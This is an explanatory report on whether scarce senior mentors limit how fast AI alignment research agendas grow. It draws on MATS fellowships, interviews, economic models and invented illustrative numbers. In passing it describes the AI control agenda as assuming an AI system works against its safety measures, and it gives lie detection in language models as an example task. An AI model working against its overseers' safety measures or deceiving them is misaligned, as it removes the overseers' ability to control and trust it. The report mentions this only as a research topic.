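# Does a shortage of senior mentors limit how fast AI alignment research agendas grow?

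## What a senior mentor does, and what it means for mentoring to be the limit

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, which is roughly the working definition in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A common, wider definition also includes a system's goals and values, but scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most of the work is on behaviour. Some researchers change how a model learns, for example by training it on human preferences. Others evaluate or monitor the resulting models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls the training side "forward alignment" and calls evaluation and governance "backward alignment".

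Alignment research is divided into agendas, which are lines of research with their own central questions, methods and leading people. Researchers in AI control, for example, assume that an AI system is actively working against its safety measures, and ask how its operators could still get useful work out of it. Debate rests on the idea that true claims are, in the end, easier to argue for than false ones, so two AI systems arguing against each other might produce answers that people can trust. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts a year of papers and posts into about 70 agendas.

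Research agendas are loosely defined. According to the survey's *Methodology* page, work may count as one agenda because of similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Anthropic's work on circuits, which traces the computations inside a language model, is a very coherent agenda. "Iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by the companies that build them, has no leader, though by the survey's estimate more than 500 people work on it. A shortage of senior mentors is a more natural worry for coherent agendas, where one or two people guide work on the central question and also train newcomers. If they run out of time, the agenda may stop growing however many people want to join it, though something else may stop it first.

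In this report, a junior researcher is someone who still needs regular guidance to produce useful work on an agenda. The term has little to do with age, since software engineers and even a few professors from other subjects have entered the field this way. Junior researchers usually take a course, then do a fellowship, then get a job. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) advises newcomers to his area, the study of what happens inside AI models, to spend at most a month on the basics, partly through a coding course called ARENA, and then to practise on throwaway projects of one to five days each.

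After that, many apply for a fellowship, a fixed-term training programme. MATS, a large one with offices in Berkeley and London, pairs fellows with alignment researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work and pays them a stipend. About three quarters of participants from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency or security. A MATS stream is a group of fellows who work on a shared agenda under one or more mentors.

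### One fellowship from the mentor's side

Mentors start work before the fellows arrive, by helping to select them. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS ran the early rounds of selection without the mentors, using a general form and a 20-minute reasoning test, then, for empirical researchers, one or two standard assessments of coding and research taste. In the last round, from October to early November, mentors read the applications to their own streams, often added interviews or work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. A matching process then combined their rankings with the applicants' own. The last round can take a lot of a mentor's time. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior figures in AI safety for MATS and noted that some mentors interviewed more than a tenth of their applicants. For a mentor with 200 applicants, that would take at least ten hours at half an hour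 per interview.

The fellow then needs a project, and mentors differ in how much of that choice they leave to the fellow. In the summer 2026 streams at MATS, one mentor in AI control offered several projects and also heard the fellow's own ideas. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream set the direction and left the tactics to the fellow. A stream on the mathematical foundations of agency left the topic open for discussion until about the second week. Anthropic's mentors run the process collectively, according to the page for MATS's Autumn 2026 programme. Researchers pitch projects at an opening session, and fellows try some out for about a week and then state their preferences. Whoever pitched the chosen project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say over its key milestones.

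The mentor and fellow then meet every week. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, two to three hours is not uncommon. In a typical meeting, the fellow goes through a log of the week's experiments and the two decide what to try next. Few mentors promise hands-on help. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's autumn programme offered half an hour every Monday and Thursday for high-level guidance and said they would not debug code.

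Much of that hour goes on judging results. Nanda tells newcomers to assume by default that their research is false, and part of a mentor's job is to find out how. The fellow may have compared a new method with a weak alternative, shown only the examples that came out well, or run an experiment whose result would fit either of two explanations. Someone also has to say when to give up. Nanda suggests working in sprints of one to two weeks and dropping the direction after each sprint unless it looks truly promising, and he considers a mentor's pressure to change course extremely valuable. People who have spent a month on an idea find it hard to put that pressure on themselves.

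Towards the end, the mentor helps turn the work into something others can read. MATS fellows usually write a research plan partway through and present a poster at a closing symposium, and many go on to write a paper. The fellow can do most of the drafting, but the mentor decides what the paper may claim. Nanda recommends one to three claims, each with its evidence.

Finally, the mentor recommends the fellow. MATS offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's written plan and poster. About three quarters of fellows continue. When the fellow later applies for jobs, the mentor is the person who can tell an employer what the fellow did unaided.

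### Which of these tasks need research taste

Research taste is judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, how to scope them and when to stop. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) uses the term more narrowly, for the ability to choose good problems, but the wider sense fits a mentor's work better because so much of that work comes after the choice. Taste takes a long time to acquire because feedback is slow. A bug in the code shows up within minutes or hours, but a researcher may need months to learn that an idea was poor. Junior researchers can therefore learn to program experiments well before they learn to judge them, and they rely on their mentor's judgement in the meantime.

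Mentors need taste to choose and scope a project, decide what to try next, interpret results and judge when to abandon a direction. A programme can take over many of the tasks that don't require taste, such as screening hundreds of application forms, finding bugs, booking computing time and getting visas. MATS supplies money, housing, offices and training, along with research managers who handle planning, progress and obstacles so that the mentor doesn't have to.

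The recommendation fits neither group well. It takes little time to write and doesn't require great taste in choosing problems, but the mentor can't delegate it to an assistant, because it carries weight due to who signs it and because that person watched the fellow work.

Mentors who lend juniors their taste also shape what those juniors work on at all. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on expert views of research with human participants in AI safety and ethics, describes mentorship as a significant means of gatekeeping over methods. Supervisors often discouraged juniors who wanted to run such studies, and some juniors had to hide their interest. Counting mentors can therefore be misleading, because adding ten who all favour the same methods barely helps a junior whose question needs different ones.

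### A formula for the limit

People often call mentors a bottleneck when they mean only that mentors are busy. The claim that matters for growth is stronger. A binding constraint is the scarce input of which more, with all else unchanged, would let the agenda grow. For the number of junior researchers that an agenda can use at one time, J, a simple formula makes the idea exact:

J = min(S·h/m, P, F/c, A)

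S is the number of senior mentors, h is the hours each gives to juniors per week, and m is the mentor hours one junior needs per week to make good progress. Sh/m is therefore the number of juniors the mentors can guide. P is the number of pieces of work that people can do separately, with one junior to a piece. F is the money available for a year, and c is the yearly cost of one junior, which includes more than a salary. For its winter 2027 cohort, for example, MATS provides each junior with a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food for a programme of about three months. A is the number of qualified applicants. The formula takes the smallest of the four terms because none can replace another. A junior needs both guidance and an income, for example.

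In an illustrative example, an agenda has 2 mentors who each give 6 hours a week. Each junior needs 1.5 of those hours, say an hour's meeting and half an hour of reading and messages, so the mentors can guide 8 juniors. The problem splits into 20 pieces, 40 qualified people have applied, and a funder has given $600,000. At $100,000 per junior, the money pays for 6, so J is 6. The table varies two of these numbers.

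| | Mentors can guide | Separate pieces | Money pays for | Qualified applicants | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mentors, $600,000 | 8 | 20 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| 3 mentors, $600,000 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 mentors, $1,200,000 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| 3 mentors, $1,200,000 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 40 | 12 |

At the start, money is the limit, so a third mentor doesn't let the agenda add anyone. Doubling the money without adding a mentor lets it grow only to 8 people, because mentors then become the limit. With both changes it reaches 12 people. Money and mentors are then both fully used, so growing further would take more of both.

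The first row also shows why a mentor's full diary is weak evidence that mentoring is the limit. Six juniors need 9 of the 12 mentor hours. In practice the mentors would use the other 3 hours too, giving each junior 2 hours instead of 1.5, and would feel fully booked. A better test is what happened when a mentor arrived or left while funding and the research problem stayed the same. Such evidence is much harder to find than reports that mentors are busy.

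The formula is a simplification, because its terms can affect one another. The mentor is often the one who divides the problem into pieces, so P may rise with S. Funding can also depend on mentors. Funders of independent research told yams and colleagues that they would rather see proposals on a few existing directions, including the agendas of MATS mentors, than on many new ones. And m falls as a junior gains experience. Some juniors eventually become mentors, which raises S, so an agenda's growth over several years depends on how quickly that happens. J is only the maximum number of people at one moment, and it doesn't measure how much they discover.

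### Programme, field and agenda

The question "Are mentors the bottleneck?" can be about a training programme, the whole field or a single agenda, and people tend to switch between the three.

Mentoring limits a programme if a shortage of mentors stops it from taking more fellows. For MATS's summer 2025 programme, 115 prospective mentors applied and 57 took part, according to the programme's page. So a lack of volunteers probably did not limit the size of that cohort, although the totals do not show how many of the 115 were senior enough or worked on the agendas that fellows wanted.

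*How much technical talent is there* (2026) opens by calling access to technical talent the bottleneck for AI safety and alignment work, and looks for that talent in consulting firms. By contrast, yams and colleagues started from the claim that the field mainly lacks research leadership, and found it somewhat accurate. It held mostly for mid-sized organisations that needed more leadership time. Smaller ones had usually formed around a founder's vision and already had plenty of ideas to pursue.

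A claim about one agenda can be sharper still. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of AI models, wrote that management capacity was likely to limit its growth. That may well have been right, and it would tell an outsider next to nothing about debate or AI control. (Management is also a wider thing than mentoring, and a team can lack one while it has enough of the other.)

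The three answers can differ even when everyone has the numbers right. Suppose a field has two agendas, both with plenty of problems and applicants. Agenda X has mentors for 20 juniors but money for only 5, while agenda Y has money for 20 but mentors for only 5. The field as a whole has mentors for 25 juniors and money for 25, yet it employs only 10, 5 on each agenda. A new mentor would let Y take on several more juniors but would add none to X. Field totals can therefore overstate how many juniors the agendas can use, though they never understate it.

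If funders move Y's spare money to X, the field grows from 10 juniors to 25 without any new mentors, so the distribution of money was limiting the field as a whole. Agenda Y still has 5 juniors because it was limited by its mentors from the start, and X's mentors could help only by learning to judge a different set of problems.

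## The view that mentor time sets the pace

People who think mentor time sets the pace believe that most agendas have money for more juniors than their senior people can guide. John Teichman set out this view after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025 for MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. Their organisations included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and grant-makers.

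Teichman found that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Even when an organisation has money, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors "before quality degrades", and growing too fast may overwhelm the seniors it already has. Organisations therefore look for people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute right away. Teichman calls this hyper-selectivity.

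The shortage of mentor time also affects which evidence employers trust. They give most weight to their own experience of working with a candidate, or to a reference from a colleague whose standards they know, because a bad hire would use up supervision they can't spare. They give little weight to an ordinary academic reference, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

If Teichman is right, the shortage partly sustains itself. Juniors mostly acquire research taste by working under someone who has it, so an organisation that hires only people who no longer need training produces few new seniors and faces the same shortage a few years later.

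The evidence is thin for such a strong claim. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of interview impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 named supervision as their main obstacle. MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field. Its main work is training juniors under mentors, so it gains if readers conclude that such training is scarce and valuable, and the report ends with an appeal for donations. The earlier MATS interviews by yams and colleagues, which Teichman's report updates, had found the claim about missing research leadership only somewhat accurate. A few of the larger organisations in Teichman's report could have supervised more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

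Choosy hiring is also weak evidence by itself, because an employer with one salary to pay and 200 applicants would be choosy however many mentors it had. A funded post that stays empty is stronger evidence, and Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, says hiring managers report this.

### Kidd's case for research leads

Kidd (2023) distinguished research leads from research contributors in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*. A lead has a worked-out idea of how AI could go wrong and how the research would help, while a contributor runs the experiments. Contributors are easier to train because coding courses such as ARENA can expand by hiring machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, but a future lead needs time with one of the few experienced alignment researchers.

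Kidd thought, for several reasons, that contributors can't carry on without a lead. Alignment research has little "ground truth", so a successful experiment may have no bearing on the danger it was supposed to reduce. Much of the work that is ready to start could also make AI more capable, and someone has to weigh that. New kinds of AI system change which dangers matter most, so the agenda has to change too.

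According to Kidd, Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, shrank partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. Kidd also reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, hired five people as soon as one new researcher joined, despite a long hiring freeze.

A senior person joined MIRI and the group grew, which is closer to a test of this view than a mentor's full diary is. But Kidd gives the case a single line and doesn't say whether MIRI's budget or plans changed at the same time. MIRI may have decided to build a new team and then looked for someone to lead it, which would explain the five hires about as well as the new leader's arrival does.

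Kidd also argued that organisations should stay small and focused, because outgrowing their research management "dilutes their vision". This could happen as a founder takes on more juniors. A founder who reads every plan from four juniors will notice when one of them drifts to an easier question. With twelve juniors and the same hours, the founder reads a third as much of each person's work and misses more of that drift. Kidd offers no case in which this happened.

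Economists have a related theory about growing firms. In QuantEcon's lecture *Organization Capital*, a firm gradually learns which tasks suit which workers. Expanding quickly therefore costs more than expanding slowly, but a firm that grows large slowly is no less efficient than a small one. Applied to research, the theory supports hiring slowly more than staying small.

On the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026, Kidd still called mentorship "the main bottleneck in AI safety", and said that MATS prefers applicants who could become research leads soonest over those the programme could improve most. A month earlier, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described the limit from the employer's side, saying that a fast-growing organisation judges candidates mainly on whether they are good enough to justify the extra management and whether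 they can soon manage others. Hiring managers had told Kidd that they had the money and a clear need, but that applicants fell short.

It is hard to see how mentors can be the field's main shortage when MATS, its largest fellowship, has more good candidates than it can use. In the February interview, Kidd said that 275 people had applied to mentor in the summer 2026 programme and that MATS had turned away about 80% of them. Kidd also described passing on to other programmes at least a hundred would-be mentors who were good enough but had missed out.

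A partial answer is that mentoring a fellow requires much less of a senior person than supervising an employee. A fellow needs about an hour a week for about three months, with the programme handling the rest, while an employee needs guidance for years. There could easily be plenty of senior people willing to mentor fellows but a shortage of those able to supervise employees. Kidd's claim is therefore more convincing about supervision inside organisations than about mentorship in general.

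### Why an expert's attention runs out

Two economic theories help explain why adding juniors to one mentor eventually stops being worthwhile. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, modeled a population whose members differ in managerial talent to work out who would become a manager or an employee and how large each manager's firm would be. In his model, a better manager gets more from the same staff, but every manager has a limited span of control, so each additional employee adds less than the one before.

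In a simple version of this view, a group's output is x·n^γ, where x is the mentor's talent, n is the number of juniors and γ is between 0 and 1. As an illustration, if x is 1 and γ is 0.5, one mentor with 8 juniors produces √8, or about 2.8 units. Two equally talented mentors, each with 4 juniors, together produce 2 × √4, or 4 units, which is 41% more from the same total of 8 juniors.

A new mentor can therefore help an agenda discover more even if the agenda adds no juniors. The formula for J leaves out this effect because it counts people and treats the limit as a hard cap. In Lucas's theory, returns diminish gradually as a manager takes on more people, which is closer to Teichman's account of degrading quality. However, Lucas tested the theory on changes in the average size of American firms over time, and research groups may not follow the same curve.

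In Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, published in 2000, experts spend time only on problems that other workers can't solve. Workers meet problems of varying difficulty, learn to solve the common ones, and pass the rest to an expert. This saves effort because workers don't all have to be taught the answers to rare problems when one expert can use those answers on their behalf.

In mentoring terms, the hours that a junior needs each week are:

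m = k·(1 − s)·c

Here k is the number of problems a junior meets in a week, s is the share they solve alone, and c is the mentor time each remaining problem takes. A junior who meets 10 problems, solves 85% of them alone and needs an hour's help with each of the others uses 1.5 hours of mentor time a week. A mentor with 6 hours a week can guide 4 such juniors. The mentor could guide 12 if each junior solved 95% of their problems alone, but only 2 if each solved 70%.

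So an employer short of mentors has good reason to be very selective. The difference between 85% and 95% triples the number of people one mentor can supervise, though it may look small at an interview.

It also means that two of the terms in the formula for J are tangled together. A, the number of qualified applicants, depends on how much help an employer can afford to give. An organisation with spare mentor hours could call the 70% junior qualified, while one with none could not. When hiring managers complain of too few qualified applicants, they may be describing a shortage of mentors without knowing it. (They may also simply mean that the applicants are weak.)

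Some evidence from other kinds of work supports the theory. Garicano and Hubbard fitted a model of this type to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*. They estimated that handing problems up a hierarchy raises the profession's output by at least 30%. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg reviewed the wider literature in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* and concluded that early empirical work had confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though they had developed much of it themselves.

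A junior lawyer can often tell when a question is too hard, but a junior researcher may be sure of a false result and so never ask for help. The mentor then has to check work that the junior thinks is fine. This checking makes mentors scarcer still, and the formula for m leaves out the time it takes.

### How fast mentors can multiply

A funder can double an agenda's budget in a week, but new mentors take years to develop because most start as juniors under current mentors. The view that mentor time sets the pace is therefore strongest as a claim about growth over time.

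Suppose that each mentor guides h/m juniors at once and that training lasts T years. Each year, 1/T of those juniors finish. A share q of them become mentors on the same agenda, and existing mentors leave at a yearly rate d. The number of mentors then grows at the rate

g = (h/m)·(q/T) − d

Suppose each mentor has 4 juniors, training takes 3 years, 15% of trainees become mentors, and 10% of mentors leave each year. Then g is 4 × 0.15/3 − 0.1, or 10% a year. If growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g, or about 7 years. These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows the effect of changing some of them while keeping training at 3 years.

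| | Juniors per mentor | Share who become mentors | Mentors leaving per year | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 15% | 10% | 10% | 6.9 |
| Twice as many juniors | 8 | 15% | 10% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Twice the share | 4 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Half as many departures | 4 | 15% | 5% | 15% | 4.6 |
| Twice as many juniors, badly trained | 8 | 5% | 10% | 3.3% | 21 |

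Doubling the share of trainees who become mentors has the same effect as doubling the number of trainees, because the formula multiplies the two. Either change triples growth, since the number of new mentors doubles while departures stay the same. A programme that reports only how many people it has trained therefore omits an equally important factor, the share who become mentors. If that share were below 7.5% in the starting case, the agenda would slowly lose mentors, even if those it had were busy teaching.

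The last row of the table makes Kidd's warning about outgrowing management more precise. Taking on twice as many juniors helps only if the share who become mentors falls by less than half. If that share falls from 15% to 5%, growth drops to a third of what it was. For the first few years the agenda would still seem to be thriving, because it would have twice as many people.

Trainees who leave for other agendas also lower q. If a student of interpretability goes on to mentor people in AI control, interpretability loses a potential mentor and AI control gains one, so the field as a whole loses none. The mentor shortage can therefore be worse for a single agenda than for the field.

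### The risk of having one mentor

Growth rates are averages, so they are unreliable for an agenda with only one senior person. If that person trains 4 juniors and each has a 15% chance of becoming a mentor, the chance that none does is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. The agenda would then still depend on the same person after three years of their teaching time. With 10 mentors and 40 trainees, the chance of getting no new mentor is 0.15%.

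The calculation treats the four juniors' choices as independent, which is optimistic. One high-paying employer could hire all four, or they could all lose faith in the agenda at once.

In the starting case, each mentor produces a successor about once every five years and stays for ten years on average. If both events happen at random at those rates, the chance that an agenda with one mentor eventually has none is the rate of leaving divided by the rate of gaining successors, which is 0.1/0.2, or one half. This is a standard result for birth-and-death processes. For an agenda that starts with three mentors, the chance is one in eight, even though both agendas have the same expected growth rate of 10% a year.

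### Where the assumptions give way

On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd estimated that the AI safety field was growing by about 25% a year, which gives a rough check on the growth formula. If the number of mentors grew at the same rate and the other values stayed as in the starting case, about a quarter of trainees would have to become mentors, which seems high but possible.

Some teams have grown much faster. Kidd said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling each year, and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. To triple every year by training its own mentors, a team would need about nine in ten of its trainees to become mentors. A team that grows this fast must be hiring seniors who trained elsewhere, or giving each manager more people. Hiring seniors from other alignment groups can remove one team's limit without changing the field's.

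Kidd also described giving each manager more people, which raises the total. Some managers at OpenAI had between 10 and 20 people reporting to them, and one on Anthropic's team had 18. These numbers are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of 4. Managers can spend more hours on guidance or give each person less of it, and experienced staff need less. The extra hours usually come out of the manager's own research time, and on a small agenda that research may be most of the progress.

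Kidd also said that applications from would-be mentors were growing by about 50% a year, twice as fast as the field. This is weak evidence that something besides the supply of mentors limits the field's growth. Applications are a poor measure of supply, because MATS had only just held its first open round for mentors and had started to advertise. Kidd guessed that the field grows more slowly than applications to MATS because employers set a very high bar and too few people start organisations.

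The assumed three years of training may be too long. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that many MATS fellows have mentored others at AI Safety Camp, a project-based programme for newcomers, during their fellowship or straight after its extension. Others have mentored at SPAR, a part-time remote programme. If training took only one year, the number of mentors in the starting case would grow at 50% a year and double in about 17 months.

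But a fellow who mentors beginners is not yet a senior mentor. They can check code and pass on what they have just learned, but they have seen few research directions succeed or fail, and an employer who has never heard of them won't give their recommendation much weight. Some of Teichman's interviewees found three-month fellowships too short even to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. T should therefore run until other people trust the junior's judgement, which could be years after the fellowship ends. Teichman also expects AI tools to raise the standard people must reach, which could make T longer.

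The growth formula also assumes that no senior people arrive from other fields. Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers to apply by November 22, 2026 for paid residencies of six weeks to six months. Applicants did not need a background in machine learning. Anthropic reasoned that AI research increasingly needs people who can frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, and that senior people in other fields often have those skills already. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

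Mentors who join from outside make the most difference to small agendas. An agenda with 5 mentors that grows 10% a year gains one new mentor every two years from its own trainees. Adding one outsider a year would triple that rate. At the same growth rate, an agenda with 50 mentors gains five a year from its trainees, so one outsider a year would increase its gains by only a fifth.

Changing fields can be hard even for experienced people. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering AI safety as the most complicated career move they had made. They came from technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications, so a physics professor who has spent years choosing research problems might find it easier. But that experience may not be enough to choose good problems in alignment, because a newcomer does not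 yet know which ideas have already failed.

Newcomers of this kind also need mentors at first, and Anthropic pairs each resident with one, but they need mentoring for much less time than juniors do. At 1.5 hours a week, a six-month residency takes 39 mentor hours, while a junior's three years take 234. If 15% of juniors become mentors, producing each new mentor takes about 1,560 hours of mentoring. Even if only 10% of residents became mentors on the agenda, each would take 390 hours, a quarter as much.

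## The view that the structure of the problem sets the pace

More mentors help an agenda only if there is separate work for their juniors to do. Some questions split into experiments that many people can run and check, but others need one person to keep the whole problem in mind, and extra people add little to those however well they are taught. People who think the structure of the problem sets the pace believe that the most important questions in alignment are of the second kind. They expect P, the number of separate pieces of work, to be the smallest term in the formula for J.

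### Adding people to a late project

The best-known version of the argument comes from software. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks drew on managing IBM's OS/360 project to argue that people and months are not interchangeable. Twice as many workers can reap a field in half the time, but a pregnancy takes nine months however many women are involved. Most programming falls in between, because people can share the work but have to coordinate.

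Coordination takes time in two ways. Every newcomer needs training, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of people. Workers may also have to keep their parts consistent with everyone else's, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair spends a combined two hours of that on coordination, ten people form 45 pairs and lose 90 hours, which leaves the output of 7.75 people. Twenty people produce the output of 10.5, but thirty produce the output of only 8.25. If the work is so interdependent that each pair needs eight hours, five people produce the output of three, and adding a sixth does not increase it.

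In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, and the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. That leaves 9 person-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working, so 7 person-months remain when all five start working together. Five people could do that in 1.4 months and finish slightly earlier than the original three would have. But the manager also has to divide the work again, which wastes some of what people have done, and testing takes longer. Brooks concludes that the larger team finishes no sooner.

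Brooks quantifies only one loss, the month spent on training. The project loses three person-months because neither the trainer nor the two newcomers do any of the planned work during that month. So his argument about structure is partly about the time of experienced people.

Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later, also applies best to projects with a deadline. A research agenda that runs for ten years has time to make up for a few months spent training new people. Brooks admitted to "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated the law. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, points to open-source software as an exception. Strangers can fix separate bugs in the same program with little coordination, partly because anyone can run it to see whether a fix works.

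### Research that has to happen in sequence

*A note about differential technological development* (2022) applies a similar idea to alignment. Its author, Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, asks readers to suppose that aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces that extra people can't shorten. The table shows how long the whole job takes if everyone stays busy for as long as there is work they can do.

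| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 80 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |

Doubling the staff halves the time needed until there are 40 people, after which extra people make no difference. Soares used the example to criticise work that helps alignment but also speeds up AI. If highly capable AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time for the four long pieces, even if the work that speeds it up also completes all 900 years of divisible work.

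The numbers are invented, so the argument depends on whether alignment contains such long pieces. Soares thinks it does wherever researchers lack the right concepts. Researchers can fairly easily divide up the work of observing how current AI systems behave, but not the work of building a theory of minds or of optimisation. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a discussion thread about how theorists could divide such work, repeats two of Soares's historical examples: Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Soares also thinks a field may need a new generation, trained on half-right concepts but young enough to replace those concepts.

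One commenter on Soares's post objected that all the examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the speed of technical progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once someone has found a framework, a great many engineers could work on it in parallel. If so, an agenda could stay tiny for years and then grow very quickly, even if its supply of mentors didn't change.

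A third commenter asked whether alignment needs a full theory. Practical methods might be good enough for today's AI systems, which could then help researchers align the next ones. Most of the disagreement about structure is over whether practical methods are enough. If they are, P is already large, and Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, lists AI control and interpretability among the many agendas that could absorb more people. If not, those agendas can grow for years with little progress on the most important questions.

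### Working before a field has agreed methods

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies abstraction and agency, suggests that theoretical work is so hard to share because the field lacks both answers and an agreed way of posing the questions. His *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) compares the field to optics before Newton, as the historian Thomas Kuhn described it, when each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations, chose which experiments mattered, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature.

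In such a field, juniors have no standard method to learn and apply to new cases. Researchers also struggle to build on one another's results when they don't share definitions. Wentworth concludes that the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of its senior researchers. This is a problem for the view that mentor time sets the pace, since a mentor who passes on research taste may also pass on the wrong way of seeing the problem.

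Wentworth's own career shows that someone can start an agenda without first training to work on an existing one. He left a data science job in late 2018, tried several things, and had his first grant about a year later. But his undergraduate studies were unusually broad, and we can learn little from one success about how many people tried the same thing and failed.

Even when a problem can't be divided, several people can each attempt the whole problem independently. Suppose that any attempt takes at least 20 years, plus a random wait that averages 10 more (with an exponential distribution). One researcher then needs 30 years on average. The first of five researchers to succeed needs 22 years on average, and the first of twenty needs 20.5, so going from five researchers to twenty saves only 1.5 years.

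The gains from adding researchers last longer if most attempts fail. If each researcher has a 10% chance of solving the problem, five have a 41% chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty have an 88% chance. So adding people may still help with a problem that can't be divided, provided they try different approaches. But each of them has to be able to lead an attempt, and a junior who still needs guidance adds another attempt only after learning to work alone.

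### Two tasks compared

Suppose a team has a method for detecting when a language model is lying, based on the model's internal activity, and wants to know whether it works on twenty models. The mentor first writes a procedure that specifies the questions to ask every model, a way to make the model lie on some of them, and a score for how often the method is right. Each junior researcher then runs the procedure on one model and reports the score. Anyone can check a score by running the test again, and a mistake on one model doesn't affect the other nineteen results. Finally, the mentor compares the scores and tries to explain the failures.

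If preparation takes two weeks, testing each of the 20 models takes one week, and the final comparison takes one week, a single junior finishes the job in 23 weeks. Five juniors finish in 7 weeks and twenty in 4, but a twenty-first would not speed up the job because there would be no model left to test.

Now suppose the team wants the right definition of an agent, which is, loosely, something that pursues goals. A good definition would let a researcher examine a physical system, such as a trained AI, and tell whether it contains an agent and what that agent's goals are. *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022) discusses agency in *E. coli* bacteria and in financial markets, and a general definition has to handle cases as different as these.

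A researcher might start by defining an agent as anything that behaves as if it were maximising some quantity. A bacterium that swims towards sugar fits this definition, but so does a ball rolling downhill, which behaves as if it were trying to get as low as possible. To exclude the ball, which stops in the first hollow, the researcher adds that an agent must get around obstacles. But the definition may also exclude markets, because traders want different things and there may be no single quantity that the market as a whole maximises. The researcher can decide that markets aren't agents or weaken the definition. A weaker definition might include the ball again, so the researcher has to recheck the earlier cases.

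It is hard to see how twenty juniors could share this problem. If each takes one case, they produce twenty definitions that each fit one case, and someone still has to find what the cases have in common, which was the original problem. If the mentor instead asks one junior to define "goal" and another to define the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, neither can finish without the other's answer. Whether a goal belongs to a trader or to the market depends on where the boundary lies, and a sensible place for the boundary may depend on which goals it produces.

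Checking a definition is slow too, because there is no list of right answers. Researchers may not learn that a definition is good until it leads to useful theorems or predictions, perhaps years later. Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) warns against both staying too abstract to ever produce anything concrete and adopting makeshift definitions too early. Dividing the problem encourages the second mistake, because juniors can't start on separate pieces until someone has settled the definitions.

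Juniors can share some of the work, such as looking for counterexamples or working out what a proposed definition implies. That might occupy two or three people, but twenty would find counterexamples faster than the researcher could revise the definition.

### Whether newcomers drift to easier problems

If hard problems offer juniors so little to do, newcomers may end up on easier ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that this has happened to most of the field, and that it can happen without anyone deliberately choosing easy work. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. She realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and soon has small, tangible results, so he carries on and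 funders keep paying him. As this repeats across the field, most people end up on problems where progress is easy to show.

Wentworth also thinks many people give up on a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and doubts that training can replace years of technical study. If he is right, the hardest agendas lack qualified applicants more than they lack mentors.

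The charge came up again in the comments on Kidd's post about founders, which argued that people who start organisations and training programmes multiply the number of researchers. A commenter, Jeremy, replied that it is very hard to keep those researchers from drifting to easier but ultimately useless problems. Jeremy thought MATS had drifted this way itself, dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and taking on many who worked on easy ones.

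Kidd answered that the complaint about dropped mentors concerned two people. He thought both did important research, but one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow, and both had plenty of support from PIBBSS, another research programme. MATS had relied on feedback from past fellows and on a selection committee that included experts in the mentors' field. The decision was tough, and Kidd had offered both mentors help with hiring. He disagreed that the newer mentors' problems were useless, though he accepted that choosing the committee introduces some bias.

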